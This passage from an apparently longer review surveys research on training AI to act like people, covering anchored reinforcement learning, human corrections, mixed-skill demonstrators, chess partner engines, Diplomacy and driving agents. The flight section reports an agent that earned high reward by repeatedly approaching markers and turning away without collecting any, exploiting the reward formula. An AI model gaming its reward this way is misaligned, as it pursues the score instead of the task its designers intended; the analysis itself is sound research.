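The method depends on the quality of the clone and on the choice of λ. If the clone gives an action zero probability, the agent will never take it, however good it is. If the clone gives an odd action one chance in a thousand and the action is worth 1 more than the alternatives, the agent takes it 5 per cent of the time at λ = 0.25 but 96 per cent of the time at λ = 0.1. The anchor can thus fail quite suddenly, and Cohen and colleagues' objection relies on this weakness. A strong anchor also preserves people's usual action when that action is a serious mistake.

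### Letting people correct the AI

Human-in-the-loop fine-tuning collects human actions in the situations that the AI itself gets into. In Mannan and colleagues' first study, nine people watched an AI control the pendulum and moved the joystick whenever they wanted to correct it. The system stored each moment when the person and the AI pushed in opposite directions. It then took the direction from the person but kept the size of the AI's push, so a push of 0.6 to the left became a push of 0.6 to the right. It added these examples to the original training data and retrained the network.

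Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon had proposed a similar remedy for drifting clones in 2011. In their method, the clone acts, an expert says what the right action would have been in each situation it reached, and the clone is retrained on the answers. This relies on an expert who knows the right action, but the people giving corrections in the balancing studies were disoriented. Mannan and Krishnaswamy deliberately used the disorienting display so that the AI would learn from people in that state.

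The method may therefore teach the AI people's illusions. Suppose the pendulum is leaning right and slowly falling further, and the AI correctly pushes left. The person can see the motion but has lost track of the tilt, and believes the pendulum is on the left and returning to balance. They push right to help it. The system records a disagreement, reverses the AI's correct push and trains it to make a destabilising one. Slow reactions can do similar damage, since a person who is 0.4 seconds late may still be pushing in a direction that is no longer correct. The simulation always has the exact angle, so developers could discard any correction that meets the definition of a destabilising push. This would make the AI safer to follow but less like the people it is supposed to resemble.

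So far the corrections have not had such clearly bad effects. In the first study, a network trained on people of all abilities oscillated much less after retraining. Networks trained on poor balancers or good balancers changed little, though the one trained on good balancers sometimes crashed more or made more destabilising pushes. Mannan also describes a network whose typical speed fell from 50 degrees a second to 5.

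How much the AI changes depends heavily on the training settings. Mannan and Krishnaswamy's demonstration retrains an AI on a laptop in about 30 seconds. Its supervised networks go through the new examples 20 times with a learning rate of one ten-millionth. The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment, and such a small one probably leaves a network almost unchanged. The larger study with 20 people tried rates at least a hundred times higher. For each agent trained by reinforcement learning, it kept the version that earned the most reward. This would tend to exclude versions that had learned bad corrections, but would also favour versions that had learned little from people.

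### Measuring how human an AI is

Researchers have several ways to check whether such training has worked, and an AI can look very human on one measure and not on another.

*Prediction error* measures the difference between the AI's action and a person's at each moment of a recording. In the balancing task, it was 0.013 for the supervised model, an LSTM network that carries a memory of earlier readings, and 0.803 for the reinforcement-learned agent. Because the person created every situation in the recording, prediction error can't show what the AI would do after its own mistakes. When Mannan let five LSTM networks trained on human data control the pendulum, each crashed between 8 and 18 times in 90 seconds.

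In games, the usual measure is the *share of human moves matched*, or how often the AI chooses the move the person played. It ignores how strange the AI's moves are when they don't match. It can also give a higher score to an AI that acts less like people. In the earlier example, where people choose A 70 per cent of the time, an AI that always chooses A matches them 70 per cent of the time, while one that mixes A and B exactly as people do matches them only 58 per cent of the time. No program can reach 100 per cent, because people in the same position choose different moves.

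Another approach compares the *distribution* of some quantity across many attempts, rather than individual actions. For the flight simulator, Mannan summarised each flight by measures such as the time spent upside down and the number of control reversals. He then computed the Wasserstein distance between the agents and expert human pilots, which is roughly how far one set of values would have to shift to match the other. A lower score means more human-like flying. The original agent, which had learned without human data, scored 10.62. Of seven versions retrained on human flights, six scored worse, from 11.23 to 18.79. The seventh scored 10.24 but completed the course only twice in five minutes, compared with seven times for the original.

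Mannan concludes that retraining made the agent more human-like but severely reduced its performance. That conclusion depends on one of seven versions, and the expert group had four people. The measure also has a general weakness, because an agent that made the right number of sharp turns, but all at the wrong moments, could still score well.

Human judges can notice timing and context that such summaries leave out. In the Navigation Turing Test, which Sam Devlin and colleagues at Microsoft ran in 2021, people watched pairs of videos of a character moving through a video game and could tell which one a person was controlling. The researchers also trained classifiers to replace the judges. These were good at separating people from agents but poor at predicting which of two agents the judges would find more human. In 2023 Stephanie Milani and colleagues reported an agent that judges could not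 reliably distinguish from a person. They trained it through reinforcement learning, with a reward designed to make its movement look natural, so an AI can pass such a test without copying anyone. But judges only watch an agent and don't try to work with it, so an adviser that looked perfectly human to them could still push left when its user expected right.

### Chess: copying and searching

Chess offers much better data than balancing, because websites store enormous numbers of games by players of known strength. In 2020 Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train Maia, a family of chess programs that each imitate players at one level. Each Maia chose the human's move just over half the time for players at its own level. Stockfish, one of the best chess engines, matched human moves about two-fifths of the time at most, and weakened versions of another engine, Leela,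 matched them a little less than half the time.

Maia's playing strength matched that of humans less closely. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) points out that the weakest Maia models appear to play better than the people they imitate. Players make different mistakes, and a program that always picks the most popular move avoids most of them. The strongest Maia, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays hundreds of rating points below them, except in very fast games. It only predicts the next move, whereas good players work out what will happen several moves ahead.

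Jacob and colleagues therefore added Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out possible continuations and spends more attempts on moves that are likely under the human model and on those that have turned out well so far. In effect, this maximises value with a penalty for departing from the human model. The penalty has a slightly different form from the one above, but a single setting controls its strength, as λ does there. They tested the combination with 50 attempts per move, and did the same in Go with a network trained on professional games.

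| Human model | Players predicted | Moves matched, no search (%) | Best with search (%) | Weakest anchor tested (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.3 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | Chess, rated about 1500 | 52.4 | 52.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 54.3 | 52.4 |
| Go network | Professionals | 57.8 | 58.5 | 57.1 |

The gains are small but well above the margin of error of about 0.1. The programs also became much stronger. At some settings they won more than 90 per cent of games against the same network without search, while still predicting people better than it did. A trade-off between playing well and playing like a person appeared only when the anchor became very weak.

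Search helped most with the strongest chess players. This makes sense if skilled people do something like anchored search, starting from habitual moves and correcting them by looking ahead. For weak players, a strong anchor worked best and search added almost nothing. Copying a proficient person may therefore take some optimisation as well as imitation, at least where proficiency involves planning. Jacob and colleagues did not test the programs against people.

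Maia-2, which some of the original Maia team released in 2024, replaced the separate models with a single one that takes both players' ratings into account, so that its predictions change consistently as players improve. Allie, a program from a group that included Jacob, learned which moves people make, how long they think and when they resign. It also searched longer in positions where people think longer. In online games against people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from theirs by 49 rating points on average. In 2025 the Maia researchers described a way to imitate an individual player from a small number of games. An adviser that could do this would match its own user more closely, including the user's mistakes. Tests with simulated partners address the separate question of whether such programs make good partners for weaker players.

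### Diplomacy: an anchored agent among people

Unlike chess, which is purely competitive, the board game Diplomacy also requires cooperation. Seven players fight over a map of Europe, and they can rarely advance without help from a rival. They write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time, so a player who needs support has to predict whether a rival will give it. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk and can signal their intentions only through their moves. An AI that has learned by playing against copies of itself may develop conventions that no human player shares.

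Ordinary tree search does not work when players move simultaneously, so Jacob and colleagues designed piKL. The program repeatedly simulates a round of play and records its regret for each possible action, meaning how much better that action would have done than its current policy. It then shifts probability towards actions with high regret, after subtracting a penalty for departing from the human model. The researchers proved that repeating this leads to an equilibrium in which every player's policy is the best available, given the others' policies and the penalty. In no-press Diplomacy, piKL predicted human actions as accurately as pure imitation did and played substantially better. A related method gave similar results in Hanabi, a cooperative card game.

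*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes the next version, an agent called Diplodocus, which also learned from experience by playing against itself with the human anchor in place. It assumes that other players differ in how closely they follow human habits, so it models them using a range of λ values. It chooses its own moves using a low value, which makes it strong. The human model is therefore used in large part to predict other players, while Diplodocus itself has considerable freedom to depart from what a person would do.

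The researchers tracked how often agents' top-ranked moves matched people's moves in about 630 human games that the human model had not trained on. Two agents without an anchor matched people less often as training went on. A version called Diplodocus-High improved its score considerably while continuing to match people well.

Diplodocus then played against people in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Two versions of it came first and third in the ratings, and DORA, one of the unanchored agents, finished far below both. Among the game results, this is the best evidence that an anchor helps an AI deal with real people and not just predict their recorded moves. However, the ratings only measure how well each agent did for itself. A Diplomacy player succeeds partly by anticipating others and taking advantage of them, and Diplodocus would have scored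 just as high if the other players had found its moves baffling.

Later in 2022, researchers at Meta combined this kind of anchored planning with a language model to build Cicero, an agent that plays the full game, in which players negotiate before each move. It played 40 games online against people and finished in the top tenth of those who had played more than once. Cicero had to tell its partners its plans and persuade them to go along, which is closer to an adviser's job than playing without communication.

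## Learning from good, middling and poor demonstrators

Imitation learning, human-anchored reinforcement learning and human correction all need data from people, so developers have to decide which people to record. Proficient people seldom get into serious trouble, but an adviser for disoriented pilots has to help people who are already in it. Adding recordings of unskilled people might therefore improve an AI that is supposed to act like a proficient person, even though those recordings contain many mistakes.

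### What poor performers can add

Poor performers reach situations that experts avoid. Someone who often falls to 45 degrees and sometimes recovers leaves a record of how to do it, which skilled balancers' recordings mostly lack. In their follow-up study, Mannan and colleagues trained 40 networks on recordings of people, some on good and middling balancers and others on balancers of every skill level, to test whether a network could learn from one group how to handle situations that another group never met. Poor balancers may be quite good teachers in these situations if they follow the general pattern of making destabilising pushes less often near the crash limit.

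Different people's mistakes can also cancel out. Suppose three demonstrators choose between left and right, each is right 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are right is 0.7³ = 0.343, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right 78.4 per cent of the time, more often than any one of them. A majority of eleven such demonstrators would be right about 92 per cent of the time.

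A network can take this kind of vote if it learns how often people choose each action. Its users then set a *temperature*, which controls how strongly it favours the popular choices. At temperature T, the network raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If 70 per cent of people go right, the network goes right 70 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 84 per cent of the time at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100 per cent.

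*Transcendence* (2024) tested this idea in chess. Several models trained on recorded games played better, at low temperature, than the people who had played those games. The paper attributes this to the removal of errors and offers no evidence that the models had discovered new ways of reasoning about chess. The method works only where the best move is also the most common one. If each of the three demonstrators were right 40 per cent of the time, their majority vote would be right 35.2 per cent of the time, and adding more people like them would lower that figure further.

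As with the weakest Maia models, the resulting model doesn't play quite like any of the people it learned from. This may be acceptable in an adviser, since its user probably wants the advice of a proficient person on a good day. But it means that learning from a larger and more varied group of demonstrators can make a model more proficient while making it behave less like any particular person.

### When mixing skill levels does harm

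The balancing networks can't use a vote in this way, because training moves their output towards the average of what people did. If half the demonstrators push fully left in some situation and half push fully right, the average is zero. The network then doesn't move the joystick, which none of the demonstrators did, and the pendulum keeps falling.

An uneven split does less damage. If 70 per cent push fully right and 30 per cent fully left, the average is a push of 0.4 to the right. That push is too weak, but its direction is correct, and an adviser that only displays an arrow needs only the direction. When everyone pushes equally hard, the average points the same way as the majority.

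People don't push equally hard, however. Suppose 60 per cent of demonstrators correctly push right by 0.3, and the other 40 per cent wrongly push left by 1, the maximum. The average is 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.22, so the network pushes left, as the minority did. This could easily happen in the balancing task, because skilled balancers make smaller pushes than poor ones. Mixing the two groups equally would therefore give the poor balancers more influence than the skilled ones.

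Averaging also can't remove errors that people share. If three demonstrators always make the same mistakes, a majority vote among them is right no more often than any one of them. The drift that everyone showed in the seat could therefore remain after averaging, unless some people drifted left and others right.

Mannan and colleagues suspect that people can balance badly in many ways but well in only a few, which would make poor balancers' errors more independent. They base this on networks they trained separately on data from the seat and the screen version. The two networks trained on good balancers moved the pendulum at nearly the same average speed, 53.3 and 53.0 degrees a second, while the two trained on poor balancers averaged 114.1 and 57.4. This is weak evidence because there was only one network for each combination of skill level and setup. In the screen version, the network trained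 on middling balancers also crashed more often than the one trained on poor balancers.

### Three groups of balancers

The balancing studies divide people by skill using a Bayesian Gaussian mixture model, a statistical method that Vimal and colleagues applied to the seat recordings in 2020. It assumes that the measurements come from several overlapping clusters and estimates which cluster each person most probably belongs to. The measurements included how often people crashed, how much they rocked and how often they made destabilising pushes. The 34 people fell into three groups, which the researchers called proficient, somewhat proficient and not proficient.

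For the screen version, Mannan and colleagues ranked 31 other people by combining their number of crashes in the last of twelve trials with their improvement since the first, then divided them into thirds. People in each third typically crashed more than those in the corresponding seat group, so a "good" balancer on the screen was not necessarily as good as one in the seat.

In their first study, Mannan and colleagues trained one network on the good group, one on the poor group and one on people of all abilities. The all-skills network never crashed when it balanced the pendulum alone, even before anyone corrected it. The researchers then retrained all three networks with nine people's corrections added to the original data. The all-skills network improved the most, mainly by moving more slowly and rocking less, while the other two changed little.

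Mannan and colleagues suggest that human correction works best on a network that is already proficient and has seen a wide variety of human behaviour, including poor behaviour. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the data from that of the network's design. The good network was an LSTM, which has a memory, while the poor one was a simpler type without one, and the paper doesn't specify the type of the third. The size of the all-skills network's improvement is also puzzling, because it had the most original data and the corrections probably made up the smallest share of what it learned from. Further training on the old recordings may have contributed, but the study didn't test this by retraining a network without the corrections.

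An appendix to Mannan's dissertation offers a better comparison, which includes networks of the same design trained on different groups. Each network balanced the pendulum alone for 90 seconds. The first three designs in the table have a memory and received half a second of history, while the last received only the current angle and speed.

| Network design | Crashes: good balancers only | Crashes: good and middling | Crashes: all three groups |
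|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 7 | 14 | 28 |
| LSTM | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| GRU | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Feedforward network, no history | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding middling and poor balancers to the good ones quadrupled the crashes of the simple recurrent network but reduced those of the LSTM and the GRU. Adding only the poor balancers to a mix of good and middling ones doubled the simple recurrent network's crashes, slightly reduced the LSTM's and left the GRU's unchanged. The share of destabilising pushes followed a similar pattern. When the training data went from good balancers only to all three groups, the share rose from 9.6 to 67.2 per cent in the simple recurrent network, but fell from 32.6 to 23 per cent in the LSTM and from 44 to 21 per cent in the GRU. One explanation is that the more sophisticated networks could identify the kind of balancer from recent movements, and so didn't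 have to average across all of them. Chance could equally explain it, because the table has only one network of each kind. The networks trained on all three groups also had more data, which might account for any benefit.

The networks without history suggest that poor balancers' data need not cause crashes, but they can't show that it helps, since the good balancers' data already produced none. (Their results may also contain a copying error. The good-only and all-skills versions have identical figures for tilt, speed and size of push, but different shares of destabilising pushes.)

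In an earlier experiment in the dissertation, Mannan trained a network on four people from each skill group to predict whether a person would push the joystick left, push it right or keep it near the middle 0.4 seconds later. Its predictions matched what the good balancers did 87 per cent of the time, the middling ones 78 per cent and the poor ones 69 per cent. In one mismatch, the network predicted a better response than the person made. A poor balancer was well to the right, moving faster and still pushing right. The person then let the joystick return to the middle, while the network predicted a push to the left.

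Mannan takes such cases as evidence that the network learned better decisions than some of its demonstrators made. That is plausible, because the network received the exact angle, which the disoriented person could not feel. From many recordings, it could learn that people on the right usually push left, and predict a left push even for someone who didn't make one. But Mannan gives only a few selected examples and does not count how often the network's disagreements were improvements. The network may also agree more with good balancers simply because they are easier to predict. In the cases it predicted correctly, good balancers kept the joystick near the middle about three-quarters of the time.

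### Failed flights

Unselected data gave a much worse result in Mannan's flight study, producing the agent that earned a high reward without collecting a single marker. Twenty-six people flew the simulated course, sometimes alone and sometimes guided by either an arrow pointing to the next marker or a "ghost plane" that demonstrated the AI's manoeuvres. Mannan then retrained the AI on their flights using AIRL. For behaviour cloning, he had selected only the flights in which people collected every marker, because a clone would also copy the crashes. He expected AIRL to benefit from all the flights, and tested this by training one version with the failures and others without them.

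| Flights used for retraining | Average reward | Markers collected | Courses completed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original agent) | 281.69 | 30 | 7 | 2 |
| Guided, including failures | 309.83 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Guided, successful only | 274.48 | 28 | 7 | 1 |
| Unguided, successful only | 268.45 | 17 | 4 | 2 |

The second and third rows use flights made under the same conditions, but only one of them includes the failures. The version that learned only from successes flew about as well as the original agent. The six versions trained on successful flights completed between two and seven courses in five minutes. None completed more than the original, so even good demonstrations did not make this agent more proficient.

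A useless agent could earn a high reward because of how the simulator calculates it. At each moment, part of the reward is

$$R_t = \max(3P,\,0) + \frac{1}{D}$$

where P is the plane's progress towards the next marker and D is its distance from it. When the plane flies away from the marker, P is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. A plane that repeatedly approaches a marker and turns away therefore earns the progress reward on each approach and loses nothing on each retreat. It also earns a little at every moment for being nearby. It can continue until time runs out, whereas an agent that collects all the markers ends the flight and stops earning.

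This explains the high score better than it explains the flying. In standard AIRL, the agent learns from the discriminator's reward, and the simulator's own reward only measures the result. The discriminator treats every recording as an example of how to act. It has no information about whether a pilot meant to crash, so failed flights can lead it to reward failure. Mannan gives a partly similar explanation, writing that the agent satisfied the discriminator by resembling people's strategies without pursuing the aim of the task.

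The agent's flight fits neither account well. It never reversed its controls, flew upside down or pushed the stick close to its limit, while the original agent spent three-quarters of its time with the stick near the limit. This agent seems to have barely steered, and it resembled expert pilots less than any other version did. Adversarial training is often unstable, and this attempt may simply have gone wrong.

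The flight and balancing results are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways. The balancing networks learned from the start by predicting people's pushes, while AIRL retrained an agent that could already fly. Balancing also has the same aim at every moment, so even a poor balancer often pushes the right way, whereas a pilot who has lost sight of a marker may fly aimlessly for a minute. The studies also define poor data differently. A good pilot's crash counts as poor data in the flight study, while the balancing study counts all of a poor balancer's trials as poor data, including the best one.

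Neither study settles whether an AI should learn from unskilled people. The comparisons in the balancing study either changed the network's design along with the data or tested only one network of each design. The flight study had only one agent that learned from failures. A fair test would vary the demonstrators' skill, keep the method and the amount of data the same, and repeat the training several times.

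### Estimating who is skilled

Robot researchers have studied the problem on a larger scale, because they often collect demonstrations from many operators who steer a robot's arm by remote control. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021) introduced robomimic, a widely used set of tests, and compared six learning methods on five simulated tasks and three real ones, using recordings of varying quality. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026), which reviews and tests ways to choose among such recordings, reports that they have revealed large differences between operators.

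If developers know who is skilled, they can give those people more weight. Suppose one demonstrator is right 90 per cent of the time and two others are right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors. A majority vote with equal weights is right 79.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than following the expert alone. The best weights would let the expert overrule the other two.

A program may be able to estimate these skills without anyone labelling them, because the person who agrees most with everyone else is probably the most skilled. In this example, the expert agrees with each of the others 58 per cent of the time, while the two weaker demonstrators agree with each other only 52 per cent. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) presents a more elaborate method, ILEED, which learns a policy and each demonstrator's skill together. In the paper's tests,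 ILEED produced better policies than ordinary imitation methods and accurately recovered the demonstrators' skill levels.

ILEED also allows a person's skill to vary with the situation. This would suit the balancing task, since someone who is unreliable near the balance point may be reliable near the crash limit. The program could then learn recoveries from poor balancers and ignore much of the rest of their behavior. However, the paper had not yet compared its skill estimates with the demonstrators' true skill in tasks where skill varies this way.

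Shared errors are a more serious obstacle. ILEED models a lack of skill as random noise in people's actions, but disorientation may cause systematic errors. If the two weaker demonstrators in the example suffered from the same illusion and always made the same mistakes, a program that judged skill by agreement would mistake them for the experts.

### Choosing among recordings

Other methods judge the recordings instead of the people. *Learning from the Best* (2026) selects smooth movements, using a measure that rehabilitation researchers developed for patients. On one robomimic task, a robot trained on the best 50 of 300 demonstrations had a 16 per cent higher success rate. According to the paper, jerky or inefficient demonstrations increase the variety of actions recorded in the same situation, and a clone averages those actions because it cannot predict the variation. The example of people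 pushing fully left and fully right is an extreme case. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) also looks for signs of inefficient control, by measuring how much rapid variation a movement contains. It reports consistent improvements in simulations and on real robots, including with recordings of non-experts.

In the balancing task, good balancers push in short pulses, so filtering for smooth joystick movements might discard the best demonstrators. Filtering by the pendulum's movement could work better.

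*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that choosing recordings by intuitive measures of quality sometimes led to worse performance than choosing them at random. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* concludes that measures based only on actions miss structural defects in demonstrations that harm the resulting policy. How smooth or unusual a recording looks doesn't reliably show whether it will teach the robot the wrong thing.

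A more direct approach estimates how each recording affects the finished policy. *Deployment-Time Reliability* describes Cupid, a method that has a trained robot attempt the task and uses the results to decide which demonstrations to keep. *Quality over Quantity* (2026) estimates how strongly each recorded action influences the robot's predictions on a separate set of examples. Its method outperformed selection methods based on the recorded situations and actions by up to 23.2 per cent in robomimic simulations and 30 per cent on real robots.

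These methods are designed to make a robot succeed, and none of the reported gains measures whether people would find its actions familiar. In the balancing task, selecting recordings by results alone might remove the rocking and searching that make an AI's behaviour look human. Developers could instead keep the good balancers' recordings whole and add only the recoveries from everyone else's recordings. The follow-up balancing study defines a recovery as a return from more than 20 degrees off balance to within 20 degrees, so recoveries would be easy to find.

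## Tests with simulated partners

To find out whether an AI makes a good partner, researchers often test it first with simulated people, because experiments with live participants are slow and expensive, and in driving they could be dangerous. A simulated person can work with dozens of AIs in turn without learning or getting tired, so differences in the results are easier to trace to the AIs. Researchers can also run far more trials, such as the thousands of games behind some of the chess results below. Studies of teamwork in a cooperative cooking game also use simulated partners.

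In these tests, as in the photograph test by Amin and colleagues, a simulated person trusts or distrusts an adviser only as programmed. The tests can therefore measure how much the advice helps someone who acts on it in the assumed way, but not whether real people would understand, trust or follow it.

### Balancing with digital twins

Before their experiment with real balancers, Mannan and colleagues built six simulated pilots, which they call *digital twins*. Three were networks trained on recordings of good, middling and poor balancers in the seat, and the other three were their counterparts for the screen version. Of the 26 candidate assistants, 21 were supervised models. The other five were SAC and DDPG, two standard agents trained by reinforcement learning; a version of each that cloned good balancers; and the AIRL agent, which inferred its reward from good balancers' recordings and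 then practised.

Each assistant helped each pilot in three 30-second trials, for a total of 468. The assistant suggested a push when the pendulum was more than 15 degrees from the balance point, or more than 12 degrees if a separate program estimated the chance of a crash at above 80 per cent. The pilot had an 80 per cent chance of accepting. If it did, it made the suggested push about 0.4 seconds later, with a small random error. Otherwise it made its own next move.

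The table shows how the number of crashes changed with the five assistants that the researchers later tested with people. The last column is the sum of the published figures.

| Assistant | Seat pilots: good / middling / poor | Screen pilots: good / middling / poor | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (number of crashes) | 7 / 9 / 27 | 17 / 40 / 23 | 123 |
| AIRL agent | −2 / −7 / −17 | −15 / −33 / −12 | −86 |
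| SAC | 0 / −5 / −25 | −8 / −25 / −12 | −75 |
| DDPG | +1 / −2 / −21 | −11 / −23 / −12 | −68 |
| Supervised, all skill levels, no history | −2 / +4 / −11 | −1 / −18 / −4 | −32 |
| Supervised, good balancers, 0.2 s of history | +3 / +14 / −7 | +4 / −13 / +1 | +2 |

Mannan and colleagues conclude that the assistants trained by reinforcement learning were generally better than those trained to predict human actions, and that the AIRL agent was the best overall. It was the only one of the five that reduced the average speed of every pilot. But it did little to bring them closer to the balance point, and the poor seat pilot was on average 5.4 degrees further away. This fits how the agent behaved when working alone, when it tended to hold the pendulum almost still but off balance. Its lead over SAC is also modest for a study with only one trained network of each kind.

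The assistant in the last row is nearly a copy of the good seat pilot. It had the same design and learned from the same group of people, but started from different random settings. With its help, the pilot crashed ten times instead of seven. In theory, an exact copy should not help, and here the delay probably made things worse. A short push that is right at one moment may be wrong 0.4 seconds later, while a long, steady push is more likely to still be right. None of the assistants had learned to allow for such a long delay. Real people also react slowly, so this may be a weakness of human-like advice. But a person who found the short pushes familiar might anticipate the next one and act sooner, which the simulated pilots could not do.

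Most of the supervised networks also crashed repeatedly when they balanced the pendulum on their own. The advisers therefore differed in proficiency as well as in similarity to people, so the study can't show how a proficient human-like adviser would have done.

The fixed acceptance rate is a more basic limitation. Mannan and colleagues took the 80 per cent figure from research on other tasks, because nobody had measured the rate for balancing. They had hypothesised that people would be more receptive to human-like advice, but they applied the same rate to every assistant, which ruled out any such difference. Mannan later estimated that real people followed the suggestions about 44 per cent of the time on average.

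If pilots followed every assistant's suggestions at the same lower rate, all the effects would shrink but their order would not necessarily change. The order could change if pilots followed some assistants more often than others. In the simulation, the AIRL agent prevented 2.7 times as many crashes as the better of the two supervised assistants. If the number of crashes prevented were proportional to the share of suggestions followed, the two would prevent about the same number when pilots followed 80 per cent of the supervised assistant's suggestions and only 30 per cent of the AIRL agent's. Similarity would therefore have to make pilots much more receptive to make up for the difference in the quality of the advice.

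The researchers also used the simulation to choose which assistants to test with real people. They eliminated 19 of the 21 supervised models this way, so they could not find out whether people would have eagerly followed mediocre advice from one of them.

### Chess with a weaker partner

The digital twins could reject the assistant's advice, but they never had to continue a plan it had begun. Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) studied that problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, using chess games in which each side paired a strong engine with a weak one. The weak engine was usually Maia 1100, which imitates players stronger than only about a fifth of the users of a large chess website.

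The researchers used two formats. In the *tag team*, a coin toss before every move decides which partner plays it, and the two can't consult, so the strong engine has to leave positions that Maia can handle. The researchers compare this to a self-driving car that may have to hand over to a person at any moment. In *hand and brain*, a variant that people also play, the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and Maia decides which knight to move and where. This is closer to giving advice, except that Maia has to follow it.

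The benchmark was a version of Leela that plays at a superhuman level but takes no account of its partner. Hamade and colleagues built three engines to compete with it:

- The *tree engine* is Maia with Monte Carlo tree search added, the same basic combination that Jacob and colleagues used to predict human moves.
- The *look-ahead engine* uses models of the other players to work out what is likely to happen next. In the tag team, it averages its chance of winning over the four possible results of the next two coin tosses. In hand and brain, it averages over the moves that Maia might make with each type of piece.
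- The *retrained engine* is Leela after further training on 10,000 games in which Leela and Maia played as partners.

The look-ahead engine might choose a move that Leela would reject. Suppose, for example, that one move gives a 70 per cent chance of winning if the strong engine plays its side's next turn, but only 40 per cent if Maia does. A second move gives 62 per cent and 58 per cent. Leela chooses the first move because it evaluates moves as if it will play every turn itself. But if a coin toss decides who plays the next turn, the chances average 55 per cent for the first move and 60 per cent for the second, so the second is better.

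Each new engine then played alongside Maia against a team of Leela and Maia. A draw counts as half a win, so a score of 50 per cent means the teams were equal.

| Strong partner | Tag team (%) | Hand and brain (%) | Alone against Leela (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree engine | 56.5 | 60.0 | 0.5 |
| Look-ahead engine | 66.5 | 56.5 | 14.0 |
| Retrained engine | 55.0 | 55.0 | 12.5 (tag-team version) |
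| Maia itself | 7.5 | 27.5 | 0.0 |

All three engines lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess but beat it when both sides had a weak partner. Maia, the most human-like player available, was by far the worst choice for the strong partner's role. In hand and brain, having Maia in that role was worse than having no strong partner, since Maia scored 40 per cent when it chose all its moves alone. The retrained engine still played much like Leela but was a better partner.

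An engine can therefore choose moves that a person can continue from without playing like a person itself. It can do this by using a model of its partner to predict what the partner will do. Strong human players do something similar. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that, as the brain, he often chooses a slightly worse move because it suits his partner better.

But part of the engines' success comes from tricking the opposing Maia. Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced a side's chance of winning. The look-ahead engine lost 1.37 percentage points per move, compared with Leela's 1.16, but its Maia partner lost only 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. The gap between the two Maias could arise because the engine made the game easier for its partner or harder for the opposing Maia. To separate these effects, the researchers built one version designed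 only to trick the opposing Maia, which scored 62.5 per cent, and another designed only to help its partner, which scored 57.0 per cent.

In hand and brain, the tree engine scored highest even though its choice of pieces led its partner to play slightly worse moves than Maia would have chosen alone. It seems to have won by creating difficult positions for the other side. An adviser in a cockpit has no opponent, so the 57 per cent is a better guide than the 66.5 per cent to what this kind of design might offer a pilot.

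The engines also depended on a roughly correct model of their partner. When those designed for Maia 1100 played with the stronger Maia 1900, three of the six combinations of engine and format scored below 50 per cent. Engines designed for Maia 1900 always scored above 50 per cent with the weaker Maia. The researchers suspect that the engines designed for weak players took risks to set traps, which failed against a stronger opponent. If so, developers who are unsure of a user's skill should design for a somewhat better user.

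The look-ahead engine worked well with only a rough model of its partner. Hamade and colleagues paired it with imitations of 23 individual players, while the engine used the general Maia model closest to each player's rating. Its median score was 53.3 per cent, and it was significantly ahead in 18 of the 23 cases. But when they replaced Maia with a weakened version of the engine Stockfish, which was about as strong but had a very different style, the score fell to 44 per cent. They did not test the engines with people, whose play may differ from Maia's in ways that affect the results.

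### Driving among recorded drivers

Drivers have to anticipate what other drivers will do. Developers can train a driving AI through *self-play*, in which it shares simulated roads with copies of itself. As in Diplomacy, the copies may settle on habits that people don't share, such as driving closer together than human reactions allow.

To try to prevent this, Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first cloned 30 minutes of human driving from 200 nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo, the self-driving car company. They then trained agents through self-play with a reward for reaching a destination and a small penalty for departing from the clone. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence given earlier, but with the agent and the human model swapped. It becomes large when the agent rules out something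 that people do, but the agent can still learn actions that the clone would never take, which leaves more room to correct a bad clone.

The anchored agents reached 93 per cent of their destinations and collided 3 per cent of the time, but these tests used only copies of the same agent and scenes from training. Under the same conditions, agents trained by self-play without an anchor did almost as well, reaching 93 per cent of their destinations and colliding 4 per cent of the time. The difference was much clearer in 10,000 new scenes, where one agent at a time drove among recordings of real drivers.

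| Measure | Clone | Self-play only | Self-play with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| New scenes, among copies: destinations reached (%) | 49.2 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| New scenes, among copies: collisions (%) | 14.1 | 8.9 | 6.4 |
| New scenes, among recorded drivers: destinations reached (%) | 44.0 | 67.4 | 76.3 |
| New scenes, among recorded drivers: collisions (%) | 14.4 | 27.3 | 14.7 |
| Training scenes: average deviation from recorded path | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.54 |

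The anchor roughly halved the agent's collisions with recorded drivers and brought its paths much closer to those people had taken. The clone's paths were closer still, and it collided about as often, but it frequently left the road and reached fewer than half its destinations. After watching 50 scenes, Cornelisse and Vinitsky attributed the anchored agents' lower collision rate partly to their more human style and partly to the larger distance they kept from other vehicles.

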